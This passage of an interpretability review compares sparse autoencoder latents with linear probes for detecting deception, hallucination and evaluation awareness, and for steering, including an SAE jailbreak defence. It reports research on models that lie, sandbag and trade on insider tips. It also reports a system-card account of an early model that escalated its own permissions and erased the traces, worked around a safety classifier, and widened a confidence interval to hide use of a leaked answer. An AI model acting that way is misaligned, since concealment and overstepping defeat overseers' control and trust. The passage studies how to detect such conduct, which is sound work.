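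The Matryoshka SAE's advantage did not carry over to GPT-2 Small in the study by Dalili and Mahdavi. They measured full absorption, in which all the main latents fall below a threshold and another latent supplies much of the letter's direction. Among their three standard designs, the lowest rate was 21.4%, from a design other than the Matryoshka SAE. Their own design switches groups of latents on or off together, so that a feature with several dimensions can stay in one group. It reduced the rate to 8.7% on GPT-2 Small, and to 4.4% on Mistral-7B, where an existing SAE had 17.0%. On GPT-2 Small it reconstructed activations slightly less well, and its groups were harder for a language model to describe than ordinary latents.

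*C²R* (2026) instead adds a training penalty that encourages consistency across examples. It reports the lowest absorption and splitting among designs that reconstruct activations well, but it doesn't count Matryoshka SAEs in that group.

A low absorption rate is a good sign only if the SAE has letter latents, as the sparse ReLU SAEs show. To address this, *Tree SAE* (2026), which introduces another hierarchical design, treats a latent as representing a letter only if its F1 score is above 0.4. Chanin likewise regards absorption as a test for one specific failure and left it out of the audit of general SAE quality measures.

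It is also unclear how much absorption matters outside spelling. Bolik and colleagues made prompts more specific, for instance by adding an adjective, and found that some previously active latents stopped firing. Absorption would predict this, since a latent for the more specific phrase could fire in place of a general one. But Matryoshka SAEs, which are designed to reduce absorption, showed broadly the same pattern as other designs, so they doubt that absorption was the main cause.

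## Deception and hallucination

Whether a language model is lying is harder to settle than which letter a word starts with, because it depends on the model's beliefs and goals. Researchers who compare probes and latents on deception therefore use labels that others can reasonably reject, and they sometimes unintentionally test the two methods on different concepts.

### Apollo Research's probes for strategic deception

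Much of the recent work builds on *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, a 2025 study by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. Their scenarios include role-play, insider trading and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). In the insider trading scenario, the model plays a trading agent that receives a tip it isn't allowed to use. If it trades on the tip, its boss asks whether it had inside information, and the model can lie.

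One of the study's methods adds the question "Was your last response deceptive?" after the model's response, fills in "No" as the answer, and applies a probe there. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) says the original study reported near-perfect results for this method. Its own version, trained on a different set of lies, had an AUROC of only 0.43 to 0.58 on four new datasets with Gemma-2-27B.

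In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) measured how well a linear probe transfers between Apollo's scenarios. They trained it on role-play with Llama-3.1-8B, using labels from GPT-4o. It scored 0.874 on one insider trading dataset, 0.706 on another and 0.606 on sandbagging. The activations held enough information to do better, since probes trained on each of these datasets scored at least 0.869.

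They then broke the activations into 100 principal components and retrained the role-play probe on a few of them. When they chose about 14 components using labels from the target dataset, the probe reached 0.929 on the harder insider trading dataset and 0.832 on sandbagging. In a more realistic test, they had a language model read the examples at the two ends of each component and judge which components captured a contrast that would generalize. With the 19 components selected this way, the probe reached 0.881 and 0.662. This is close to the experiment Sam Marks wanted in the dispute over harmful intent, with principal components instead of latents, and the descriptions did help.

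### Latents described as deception

In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) started from the latents instead. They adapted Secret Hitler, a party game with hidden factions. The model reads an invented transcript of the first five rounds and learns that it is the Fascist Leader and wins if the other players elect it president. In the sixth round, two players ask which side it is on. The rules forbid lying, but nobody enforces them.

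All 38 models lied at least once, though the number of trials per model ranged from 2 to 30, and Grok 3 lied in only 2 of 10. The prompt opens with an instruction to play ruthlessly to win, so the lies were not spontaneous, as DeLeeuw and colleagues acknowledge.

The team then looked at Gemma Scope latents whose automatic descriptions mentioned deception. Those described as "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation" and "falsehoods in political speech" did not activate on most of the lies. Only a latent for secrecy in interactions activated reliably. On Llama 3.3 70B, the team also turned more than 100 related latents up or down, and almost none of the changes stopped the lying without making the text incoherent.

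The study has no linear probe, so it shows latents disagreeing with the model's behaviour, not with another classifier. It also reports no firing rates and doesn't compare the lies with honest answers in the same game. Some of the lies came from insider trading transcripts that GPT-4 had produced in earlier work. Gemma only read those lies, so a latent for its own deception would not be expected to fire on them.

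When a latent described as "deception" stays inactive while a model lies, the description may be wrong and another latent in the same SAE may track lying well, or the SAE may have no such latent. A researcher can check by ignoring the descriptions and searching all the latents for one that separates labelled lies from honest answers. If one does so on new data, the description was wrong. If no latent or small group of latents does, but a probe on the raw activations does, the SAE has probably failed to capture information that the probe uses. DeLeeuw and colleagues did not run this search on their game.

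Automatic descriptions make the labelling failure quite likely. They are based on texts that activate the latent, so a latent that fires on news stories about fraud may well be labelled "deception". That label is accurate for those texts, but a model that falsely writes "I am a Liberal" has not written about deception.

The team did search for latents without using their descriptions in a second experiment, on 149 insider trading prompts. The latents' activations clearly separated responses in which the model made the trade from refusals. The most useful latents included "securities market regulation" and "quantity fields in structured data". These probably reflect whether a response contains a trade rather than whether it contains a lie. The team also showed the separation only in plots and did not test a classifier on new prompts.

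*When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) tests more directly whether suitable latents exist. It compares activations on factual statements under instructions to answer truthfully or deceptively. In each layer, it selects the two latents whose activations differ most, and some of these are active almost exclusively under one instruction. So an SAE can have latents that track instructed lying, regardless of how they are described. But because the prompts differ, these latents may be responding to the instruction to lie rather than to the lie itself.

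### Latents that fired during real cover-ups

Latents with descriptions like these do sometimes fire during misconduct. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the safety report published with the model in April 2026, describes an early version that gave itself forbidden permissions by injecting code into a configuration file. The model designed the code to erase itself afterwards. Latents for strategic manipulation fired as the model ran the cleanup commands, and one for concealed or deceptive actions fired on the line that activated the exploit.

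In another episode, the model accidentally saw the answer to its task in a database it was not supposed to read. No worrying latents were active when it wrote the search that exposed the answer. It then submitted the answer and widened the confidence interval to make the result look less suspicious. Latents for avoiding suspicion were active as it did this.

These cases differ from the Secret Agenda test in how the researchers chose the latents. DeLeeuw and colleagues picked latents by description and checked whether they fired, while Anthropic started with known misconduct and looked at which latents were active. The second approach is much more likely to find a latent whose description fits, and without a false alarm rate on transcripts without misconduct, it is hard to say how much evidence the match provides. The model had also called one plan "sneaky" in its written reasoning, so the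 latents might have been responding to its words.

In a third episode, secrecy latents fired while the model was working around a safety classifier that had blocked it, although the text did not refer to concealment. A tool that translates activations into sentences suggested that the model treated its workaround as legitimate. Anthropic concludes that the latents tracked the act of circumventing a check rather than a belief that doing so was wrong.

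### Comparisons with the same labels

A fairer comparison gives both methods the same examples. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) trained one lie detector on raw activations and another on SAE latents. With 3,250 labelled examples, the raw detector had an AUROC of 0.993 and the SAE detector 0.903. They thought the SAE detector might do better when labels were scarce, but the raw detector was still well ahead with 300 examples.

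Moustafa and colleagues trained both kinds of probe on 1,000 examples from DolusChat, a dataset of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, and tested them on four other kinds of lie. They used Gemma-2-27B and an SAE with 131,072 latents. The last two columns give scores for probes that were allowed to learn from half of each test set, using activations from Apollo's follow-up question:

| The model's lie | Raw | SAE | Raw, same dataset | SAE, same dataset |
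|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims a false identity | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Denies knowing the user's gender | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Picks a wrong answer to a hazardous question | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Denies knowing how to do something hazardous | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

The gap between probes on raw activations and probes on latents nearly disappears here, but mainly because both fail on most of the new lies. When trained on the same kind of lie they are tested on, both do much better and still score almost the same as each other. For these datasets, the kind of lie used in training affected scores far more than the choice between activations and latents.

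Scores as low as 0.31 mean that the probes systematically rated honest responses as more deceptive than lies. On another model, Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, a raw probe scored about 0.14 on the same dataset. Moustafa and colleagues suggest that the model represents direct fabrications and false denials of dangerous knowledge in opposite ways. Many of these denials may instead be refusals that the model has learned to give automatically and that are wrongly labeled as lies.

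Studies of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, raise similar problems. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) selects its sycophancy latents by description, so the selection could go wrong in the same way as in the Secret Agenda study. *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) uses labels and finds that an SAE probe is less accurate than a raw one. It still treats the SAE probe as better for locating sycophancy, because a few latents have large weights and the rest are near zero. That pattern is weaker evidence than it looks, because a latent that never fires on the training data can keep a near-zero weight whatever the concept is.

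### Hallucination detectors

A hallucination is an answer that the facts or the supplied text do not support. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares several detectors on RAGTruth, a dataset in which people marked unsupported claims. In one example, the model has to describe a restaurant from structured data that list no WiFi, but it writes that the restaurant has free WiFi.

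These are AUROC scores for Llama-2-7B:

| Task | Linear probe | SAE classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions | 0.690 | 0.711 |
| Writing from structured data | 0.656 | 0.639 |
| Summarising news | 0.638 | 0.618 |
| All three together | 0.795 | 0.711 |

The linear probe and the SAE classifier differ by about 0.02 on each task separately, but the probe leads by more than 0.08 on all three together. The most likely reason is that the probe makes better use of the type of task. About 86% of the answers written from structured data contain hallucinations, compared with roughly half in the other tasks, and a linear probe can recognise the structured prompts perfectly. Dubanowska and colleagues found that a rule that labels every answer to a structured prompt a hallucination, without using activations, scores 0.712, almost the same as the SAE classifier's overall score of 0.711.

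Judging by the published precision and recall, the SAE classifier's AUROC scores were calculated from its yes-or-no predictions rather than a full ranking. Using yes-or-no predictions usually lowers AUROC. The linear probe's scores seem to have been calculated the same way, so the comparison is probably fair.

Neither method worked on other data. After training on RAGTruth, the linear probe scored 0.514 on SQuAD, a dataset of questions about short passages, and the SAE classifier scored 0.485. Transfer between tasks within RAGTruth was no better. The linear probe scored between 0.45 and 0.56, and the SAE classifier labeled almost every answer as a hallucination.

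The labels could explain part of this failure, because people labelled RAGTruth, while a language model labelled the SQuAD answers by comparing them with reference answers. More importantly, "hallucination" describes how an answer relates to a source, and models can get an answer wrong for many reasons. The model may have overlooked the WiFi entry or repeated a pattern from other restaurant descriptions, and these two errors need not share an internal variable. Dubanowska and colleagues recommend looking for narrower properties, such as whether the model has information about a particular entity.

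### Which outputs count as deceptive

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers do not yet have the examples needed to test a deception detector. They focus on strategic deception, in which a system tries to cause a false belief to achieve a goal. Labeling an output as strategic deception requires knowing what the model believes and wants, and they see three obstacles to knowing this.

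Some deceptive behaviour may be just a learned response to a cue. For example, a model trained to give wrong answers whenever the user is called Alice is probably not trying to make Alice believe anything. A detector of deceptive intent would be correct not to flag these answers, but a benchmark that labelled them deceptive would count this as an error.

Role-play is another obstacle. In one scenario from MASK, a benchmark for honesty, the model plays a secret service agent who hides a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with stage directions about its posture and eye contact, as if it were writing fiction. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda raise the same doubt about Apollo's insider trading scenario, in which the model plays a trading bot with an elaborate persona. The doubt applies at least as strongly to Secret Agenda, where a latent for real intent to deceive might have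 been inactive because the model was playing a game.

A prompt can also change what the model believes. When the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, they found it very hard to make Gemini drop the claim. After MASK prompts, however, telling the model to stop role-playing almost always made it identify itself as Gemini. They conclude that the Qwen prompt probably changed the model's belief about its identity, in which case its false claim was not a lie.

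One way around these problems is to detect statements that the model believes to be false, whether or not it intends to deceive, but this still requires knowing what it believes. Researchers can also label a response as deceptive when the model's written reasoning states a plan to deceive, but then they can't tell whether the detector would catch deception that the model does not write down. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda accept that detectors trained on simple lies might generalise to strategic ones, but argue that testing this requires examples of strategic deception that researchers can label with confidence.

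A probe and an SAE classifier trained on the same labels can be compared on how well they predict those labels, even if people dispute what the labels measure. Cundy and Gleave's SAE detector did worse than the probe on this comparison. The dispute casts doubt only on the further claim that the SAE lost information about deception.

### Awareness of being tested

Researchers can label whether a prompt comes from a test more easily than whether a response is a lie. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), linear probes distinguish test prompts from ordinary use with an AUROC above 0.7 in every model. But the label describes the prompt, and a model could encode the difference without treating the situation as a test.

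*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) tests probes on the harder task of predicting when a model will produce a marker that signals evaluation awareness. The best of ten probes had a median AUROC of 0.661 across four benchmarks. Four directions derived from contrasting prompts had medians between 0.45 and 0.56, although one scored 0.931 on one benchmark.

Latents and contrasting prompts have given similar results in at least one case. According to *Tim Hua's Shortform*, Anthropic found that latents related to evaluation became more active during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Steering with those latents and steering with vectors from contrasting prompts both made the model mention less often that it might be in a test.

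### Instructed lies and text about lying

The easiest way to collect lies is to instruct a model to lie, but a probe trained on those lies may learn something specific to the instruction. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) describes a detector that separates instructed lies from truthful responses almost perfectly. The detector flagged only 9% of the lies that an 8-billion-parameter model told without being instructed to, and 2% of those from a 70-billion-parameter model. The spontaneous lies were subtle, according to the paper, so they may have been harder to detect. Even so, a probe that scores almost perfectly on instructed lies could miss almost all of the lies that matter for monitoring.

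Existing probes also differ in the data they were built from. Of the eight that *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tests, one was built from true and false statements about cities and translations, and another from a single pair of answers, "yes" and "no", to the question "Are you a helpful AI?" A latent described as deception may respond to something else, such as stories about betrayal. *Telling FIBS* (2026) cites evidence that models represent different forms of deception differently, or along many directions at once. If so, a deception latent and a deception probe could point in quite different directions and each classify its own examples correctly.

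*AgentDecept* (2026) fed records of Gemini's actions into another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and applied probes to GLM's activations. A probe for falsification reached an AUROC of 0.979. GLM had only read the records, so the probe cannot have been detecting an intention to deceive in GLM. It presumably detected signs of falsification that a reader can recognise. Despite its high AUROC, the probe missed many cases when false alarms had to be rare. It caught 56.8% of cases at a threshold that raised false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% at a threshold that raised them on 1%.

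A truth probe may track something narrower than honesty. *Decodability is Not Causality* examines a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B when the model is instructed to give wrong answers about factual statements. Of the 100 latents most aligned with the probe, only 12 were among the 100 that most affected the choice between "True" and "False". When the researchers removed 16 latents that ranked highly for both alignment and effect, in a test of 800 statements, the model switched from "True" to "False" 86 times and from "False" to "True" 4 times, and it did not become more accurate. Those latents supported the answer "True" whether or not it was the honest answer.

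## Steering and the difference between reading a concept and changing it

When DeLeeuw and colleagues turned deception-related latents up or down, they almost never stopped the model from lying without making its text incoherent. The latents may still detect deception, because probes and encoder rows only read an activation, while steering changes it. When features have overlapping directions, as they do under superposition, reading a concept and changing it require different vectors.

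### An example with two features

Suppose activations have only two dimensions, and the model represents two features with strengths $z_1$ and $z_2$. Their directions are

$$d_1 = (1,\ 0), \qquad d_2 = (0.8,\ 0.6)$$

so the activation is

$$x = z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2 = (z_1 + 0.8\,z_2,\ \ 0.6\,z_2)$$

An SAE that had learned these features perfectly would have $d_1$ and $d_2$ as its decoder columns. But $d_1$ would be a poor probe for the first feature, because $d_1 \cdot x = z_1 + 0.8\,z_2$, which also rises with the second feature. The vector $w = (1, -4/3)$ has no such problem:

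$$w \cdot x = z_1 + 0.8\,z_2 - \tfrac{4}{3}(0.6\,z_2) = z_1$$

The first feature has no component along the second coordinate, but $w$ puts its larger weight there, only to cancel the second feature. The cosine between $w$ and $d_1$ is therefore just 0.6. Although $w$ is a perfect probe for the first feature and $d_1$ is a perfect decoder column for it, a researcher who compared the two vectors might conclude that they represent different concepts.

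For steering, $d_1$ is the better vector. Adding it raises $z_1$ by 1 and leaves $z_2$ alone. Adding $w$ changes both features, because

$$w \approx 2.78\,d_1 - 2.22\,d_2$$

Scaling down the steering vector doesn't help, because adding $0.36\,w$ raises $z_1$ by exactly 1 but still lowers $z_2$ by 0.8. If the first feature were formality and the second politeness, steering with the probe would make the model more formal and considerably less polite. The probe's score would not reveal this, since it rises by 1 whether $d_1$ or $0.36\,w$ is added.

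Amnesic probing has the same weakness. Removing the component along $w$ from $x$ leaves $(z_2 + 0.8\,z_1)\,d_2$, which removes the first feature but also changes the second. Subtracting $z_1 d_1$ would remove only the first feature.

### Converting a probe into a writing direction

Neuroscientists ran into this problem with classifiers trained on brain recordings. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) gives an example in which one sensor records a brain signal plus the heartbeat and another records only the heartbeat. The best classifier subtracts the second sensor from the first, so it gives them equally large weights, although the second contains none of the signal. In another example, one channel has a correlation of 0.83 with the label and the other only 0.04. The best classifier gives the second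 channel twice the weight of the first, and its score has a correlation of 0.92 with the label. A large weight therefore doesn't show that a sensor records the signal, and a surgeon who used the weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue.

They distinguish the weights that extract a signal from the pattern that the signal produces in the data. If the columns of $W$ are the reading vectors and $\hat{s} = W^{T}x$ are the resulting scores, the patterns are the columns of

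$$A = \Sigma_x\, W\, \Sigma_{\hat{s}}^{-1}$$

where $\Sigma_x$ is the covariance matrix of the activations and $\Sigma_{\hat{s}}$ that of the scores. For a single probe this becomes

$$a = \frac{\Sigma_x\, w}{\text{Var}(w \cdot x)}$$

which measures how much each coordinate of the activation changes, on average, when the probe's score rises by 1. In the two-feature example, if $z_1$ and $z_2$ vary independently, the formula turns $w$ into exactly $d_1$.

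Correlated features make the conversion less reliable. If $z_1$ and $z_2$ have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, the single-probe formula gives the pattern $d_1 + 0.5\,d_2$, which includes half of the second feature. Using the full formula with a perfect probe for each feature would remove this error, but researchers rarely have probes for everything that correlates with a concept.

With two classes, a simple way to estimate the pattern is to subtract the average activation of the negative examples from that of the positive ones. This difference in means is a writing direction, and it doesn't require a probe.

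Jørgensen and Hansen's *Steering LLMs?* (2026) applies the same reasoning to SAEs, treating the encoder as the part that detects features and the decoder as the part that represents them. Researchers should therefore compare a probe with a latent's encoder row, as Chanin and colleagues did when they chose their letter latents. Comparing a probe with a decoder column requires first converting the probe into a pattern. Even a good encoder row may differ from the probe, because the encoder's threshold can remove small amounts of interference that a linear probe has to cancel with its weights.

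The dot product of a probe and a decoder column, which Karvonen and colleagues use to measure absorption, is still informative. It measures how much adding the decoder column to an activation changes the probe's reading, which in the example is 1 for $d_1$ and 0 for $d_2$. It doesn't measure whether the two vectors represent the same feature.

### The predict/control discrepancy

In *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, Wattenberg and Viégas (2024) call it a predict/control discrepancy when the best vector for predicting a model's behaviour differs from the best one for steering it. They cite four earlier reports of this. They consider the discrepancy unsurprising in itself, since a probe can easily pick up redundant or spurious correlations, but they suggest a reason why language models might be especially prone to it.

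Attention layers copy information from earlier tokens, and the copy may have a different direction from the original. Suppose a toxic word's activation contains the direction $v$, and a layer adds a transformed copy, $Bv$, to the next token's activation. A probe trained on the last token of each prompt, which might be a harmless word such as "the", could then learn only $Bv$ and still predict toxic text well. But subtracting $Bv$ during generation would remove only the record that the previous word was toxic. The current word's toxicity, along $v$, would remain and might matter more for what the model writes next.

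In this picture, the best intervention subtracts both directions in different amounts. An SAE might also learn separate latents for $v$ and $Bv$. People would describe both as "toxic content", so a researcher would need experiments to find out which one to steer. Wattenberg and Viégas say this account is speculative.

### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of reading and steering with the same methods. Its concepts are automatic descriptions of Gemma Scope latents, with 500 concepts for each of two layers in the chat-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For each concept, Wu and colleagues trained the supervised methods on 144 short texts, half of which expressed the concept. The test texts included harder negative examples, which use a word related to the concept in a different sense.

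In the steering test, the model answered ordinary instructions while the researchers added a vector to its activations. Another language model gave each answer three ratings of 0, 1 or 2, for how well it included the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a zero on any rating gives 0. The researchers tried 14 steering strengths, chose the best one for each concept on half of the instructions, and reported the score on the other half.

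The table gives averages over the four layers. The team developed ReFT-r1, which trains a single direction to detect a concept and steer towards it at the same time.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Asking the model in a prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE latent chosen with labels | 0.917 | 0.157 |
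| SAE latent with the matching description | 0.695 | 0.165 |

The linear probe was one of the best methods for detecting concepts but one of the worst for steering. It detected concepts far better than the latents chosen by description, but won only 43% of the steering comparisons against them, with ties counting as half a win. This is partly because Wu and colleagues used each latent's encoder row for detection and its decoder column for steering, but used a single probe vector for both.

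The difference in means detected concepts as well as the probe did and steered more than twice as well, as expected if it is closer to the direction in which the model writes the concept. Both methods used the same training texts, so the data alone cannot explain the gap. Since they detected concepts equally well, the probe's cancelling seems to have helped detection little here, while its side effects may have hurt steering.

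Choosing a latent using labels instead of descriptions raised the AUROC from 0.695 to 0.917, but the steering score fell slightly. Wu and colleagues conclude that better classification does not directly lead to better steering. ReFT-r1 shows that a single direction can still classify and steer fairly well if it is trained to do both.

The detection scores probably overstate how well these methods identify the concepts. GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive texts, while Gemma itself wrote the ordinary negative ones, so a classifier could raise its score by recognising the writer's style. A classifier that only counted words scored 0.914. Latents chosen by description scored poorly partly because of the descriptions, which Wu and colleagues say often concern single words and miss more abstract properties.

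Some researchers steer successfully with probes. *RAPTOR* (2026) trains probes with a penalty on large weights and adds their vectors to the activations. In most cases this pushed the probe's own probability above 0.9999 or below 0.0001, as intended. That is weak evidence of control, because adding a probe's vector always raises the probe's score, whatever happens to the model's text. In a separate, more convincing test, the method controlled the sentiment of the text better than an existing method, with comparable quality. The penalty may have helped, because a very strong penalty pushes a logistic regression towards the difference in means.

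### Choosing latents by their effect on the output

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, a reply to AxBench, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) attribute the poor steering results to the choice of latents. They distinguish input latents, which mainly respond to patterns in the text the model reads, from output latents, which change what it writes. Automatic descriptions are based on the texts that activate a latent, so they give little information about its effect on the output.

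To measure that effect, the team multiplied a latent's decoder column by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final activation into predictions for the next token. This produces a list of the 20 tokens that the column most directly promotes. The input score is the share of the latent's most strongly activating tokens that appear on the list. For the output score, the team turned the latent up strongly on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and found the listed token that the model then ranked highest. If that token has rank $r$ and probability $p$, and the vocabulary has $V$ tokens, the latent's score is

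$$\left(1 - \frac{r}{V}\right) p$$

minus the same quantity without steering. This takes very little computation and no labelled examples of the concept.

A latent at layer 8 that activates on the word "primary" has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. Turning it up moderately had no clear effect, and turning it up further made the model repeat "school", as if the text followed the word "primary". A latent at layer 22 that promotes the word "hair" has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Turning it up to the right strength led the model to write a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

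The team sampled 100 latents from every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Latents in the first half of each model tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero, while the pattern reversed in the last third. Few latents had high scores of both kinds. Those that did often promoted words that commonly appear with the latent's main word. For example, a latent for "contact" made the model write "lenses".

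Arad and colleagues then repeated the AxBench steering test on Gemma-2-9B and dropped latents with low output scores. The scores for the other methods come from AxBench. LoRA fine-tunes a model by training a small number of added weights.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE latents, as AxBench reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE latents, repeated without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Output score of at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
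| Output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Asking the model in a prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |

With the strictest filter, latents steered about three times as well as AxBench had reported, and at layer 31 they beat ReFT-r1. But Arad and colleagues' unfiltered latents already scored higher than those in AxBench, so filtering accounts for only part of the improvement. It multiplied the team's own scores by 1.9 at layer 20 and by only 1.2 at layer 31. The team suggests that the difference in unfiltered scores could come from a different sample of instructions or from inconsistent ratings by the language model used as judge.

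The filter also removes the concepts whose latents have little effect, rather than finding better latents for them, while the other methods' scores cover all the concepts. In the team's random sample, a threshold of 0.01 already excluded about 60% of latents. The result supports choosing latents by their effect when a researcher is free to pick among them, but it is weaker evidence that an SAE can steer towards a particular concept someone needs.

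Jørgensen and Hansen were surprised to find that latents they had selected largely for detection also steered well, which suggests that input and output latents may not always be so distinct. They chose latents by how well their activity predicted the tags on posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where "baseball" might be one tag. For several forums, steering with the 50 best matches came close to AxBench's score for LoRA but stayed below prompting. They also applied a loose filter based on the output score, but leaving it out made only a modest difference.

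The kind of concept may explain some of the disagreement. A forum tag names the topic of a post, and a model that reads about baseball usually continues to write about it, so the same latent could both detect the topic and steer towards it. The first word of "primary school" has a much narrower effect on the next word. Simple topics are also generally easier to steer towards, and prompting also improved with the forum tags.

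*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also finds that latents with the highest statistical scores for a behaviour are not the best choice for steering. Latents that closely resemble the probe's direction tend to steer about equally well. A probe can therefore help researchers find candidates for steering, even if adding its own vector steers the model poorly.

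### Steering one concept and moving several

AxBench measures whether steering produces the intended concept, but the two-feature example shows that a vector can produce that concept and also change something else. *From Isolation to Entanglement*, which shares an author with the reply to AxBench, looks for such side effects. Its researchers generated about 382,000 training sentences from a fixed grammar and labelled each for voice, tense, sentiment and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). They could then control how often two properties occurred together, for instance by including more positive sentences about science.

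The experiments compared several kinds of SAE with probes on Gemma-2-2B and the much smaller Pythia-70M. For each property, they compared the score of the latent whose activation correlated best with the labels to a probe's score. Until the correlation between two properties in the training data reached 0.9, probes identified the properties best, usually by a wide margin, though their scores began to fall once the correlation passed 0.5. The scores of one type of SAE, trained on the differences between pairs of sentences, held steady even when the two properties always occurred together.

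Most latents helped to predict only one of the four concepts, so in that respect they looked well separated. But each concept was spread over many latents, and a k-sparse probe generally needed about ten of them before its performance stopped improving. The best single latent for past tense, for example, was therefore only part of what the SAE had learned about it.

Since most latents were specific to one concept, the researchers expected steering to be specific too. They set the best latent for a property to five times its highest normal activation, then used probes on the model's final layer to measure the change in the log-odds of every property. They defined selectivity as

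$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{|\Delta_{\text{target}}|}{\sum_{\text{others}} |\Delta_{\text{other}}|}$$

where $\Delta$ is the change in log-odds and the sum covers the values of the other three concepts. A selectivity of 0.25 means that the side effects add up to four times the intended effect.

Steering moved the target in the intended direction, but average selectivity was only 0.25 to 0.84, depending on the SAE, the model and the correlation in the training data. Selectivity compares the effect on the target with a sum of effects across several values of each other concept, so each side effect could still be smaller than the effect on the target. A few latents had much higher selectivity, up to 1.29.

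Steering with two latents at once produced almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, with an $R^2$ between 0.98 and 1.00, so interactions between latents could not explain the side effects. Each latent must have affected several concepts by itself. Its decoder column may contain some of another feature's direction, or later layers may turn a change in one concept into changes in others. For example, making a sentence more scientific could also make it sound more neutral. An SAE trained at one layer cannot reveal effects that arise in later layers.

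The design may have made the side effects larger. Steering at five times the normal maximum pushes activations well outside their usual range. The researchers also chose each latent by its correlation with the concept, which tends to select the input latents that Arad and colleagues advise against using. And they measured the changes with probes instead of examining generated text. But side effects appeared with every kind of SAE they steered, so a latent that detects only one concept may still change others.

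### A safety defence built on latents for position

Steering can also succeed with a latent that has little to do with the concept the researcher has in mind. In *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026) developed a defence against jailbreaks that wrap a harmful request in other text. They ran each request through the model with and without the wrapper, and averaged every latent's activation over the tokens of the request itself. They kept the latents whose averages shifted consistently between the two versions. In use, the defence moves these latents back towards their values for the plain request, which the model is more likely to refuse.

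The defence beat a similar method based on raw activations on all four models the team tested, including against kinds of jailbreak not used in training. The researchers use the SAE to determine one fixed vector, and once they have chosen the latents and the strength, the intervention just adds that vector to the activations.

Lin, Sondhi and Qi (2026), in *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality*, repeated the selection on another model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, and examined the 25 latents it produced. They measured how far each latent's activation depends on earlier tokens. If $p(t)$ is the share of influence that comes from the token at position $t$, the measure is the entropy

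$$H = -\sum_t p(t) \log_2 p(t)$$

The entropy of the influence distribution over tokens is zero when one token has all the influence and 7 bits when 128 tokens share it equally. A latent for the name "Robert" has low entropy, while one for expressions of uncertainty has about 5 bits.

Of the 25 latents, 21 had a value of exactly zero. They fired almost exclusively at the first position of the plain prompt, where there is no earlier context. In the wrapped version, other text comes first, so the same request no longer activates them. The selection picked them because they distinguish plain requests from wrapped ones almost perfectly, even though they carry no information about harm.

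The team then steered with each group separately. The table shows how often the model resisted a jailbreak not used in the selection, across 404 harmful requests, and the length of the added vector in each case.

| Steering vector | Length | Requests resisted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 51.1% |
| All 25 latents | 3.19 | 88.7% |
| 21 latents for position | 2.04 | 91.1% |
| 4 latents that depend on content | 2.40 | 50.4% |
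| Random direction | 2.04 | 63.0% |
| Random direction | 3.19 | 77.5% |

The position latents provided essentially all of the protection, while the content-dependent latents had no benefit. A researcher who saw only the result for all 25 latents together might well have concluded that the SAE had found the model's representation of harmful intent. That label would be wrong, even though the defence would still be useful. Lin and colleagues can't yet fully explain why steering with the position latents works.

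A random direction with the same length as the full vector produced about 70% of the full vector's improvement, so much of that improvement may come from disturbing the activations in almost any direction. The 21 latents for position produced an improvement of 40 percentage points, compared with 12 for a random direction of the same length. Those latents therefore have a specific effect, though not the one that a label such as "harmful request" would suggest. The ablation on "short" was a stricter test because it isolated the probe's direction within a single latent.

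Lin and colleagues found an even smaller difference when they steered the same model to improve its mathematical reasoning. Turning up the latents that depend on the most context raised its accuracy on 500 problems from 86.5% to 91.1%, while turning up the same number of random latents raised it to 90.1%. On two other models, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B, latents that depend on a lot of context did worse than random ones and worse than no steering.

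## Tests in which the right answer is known

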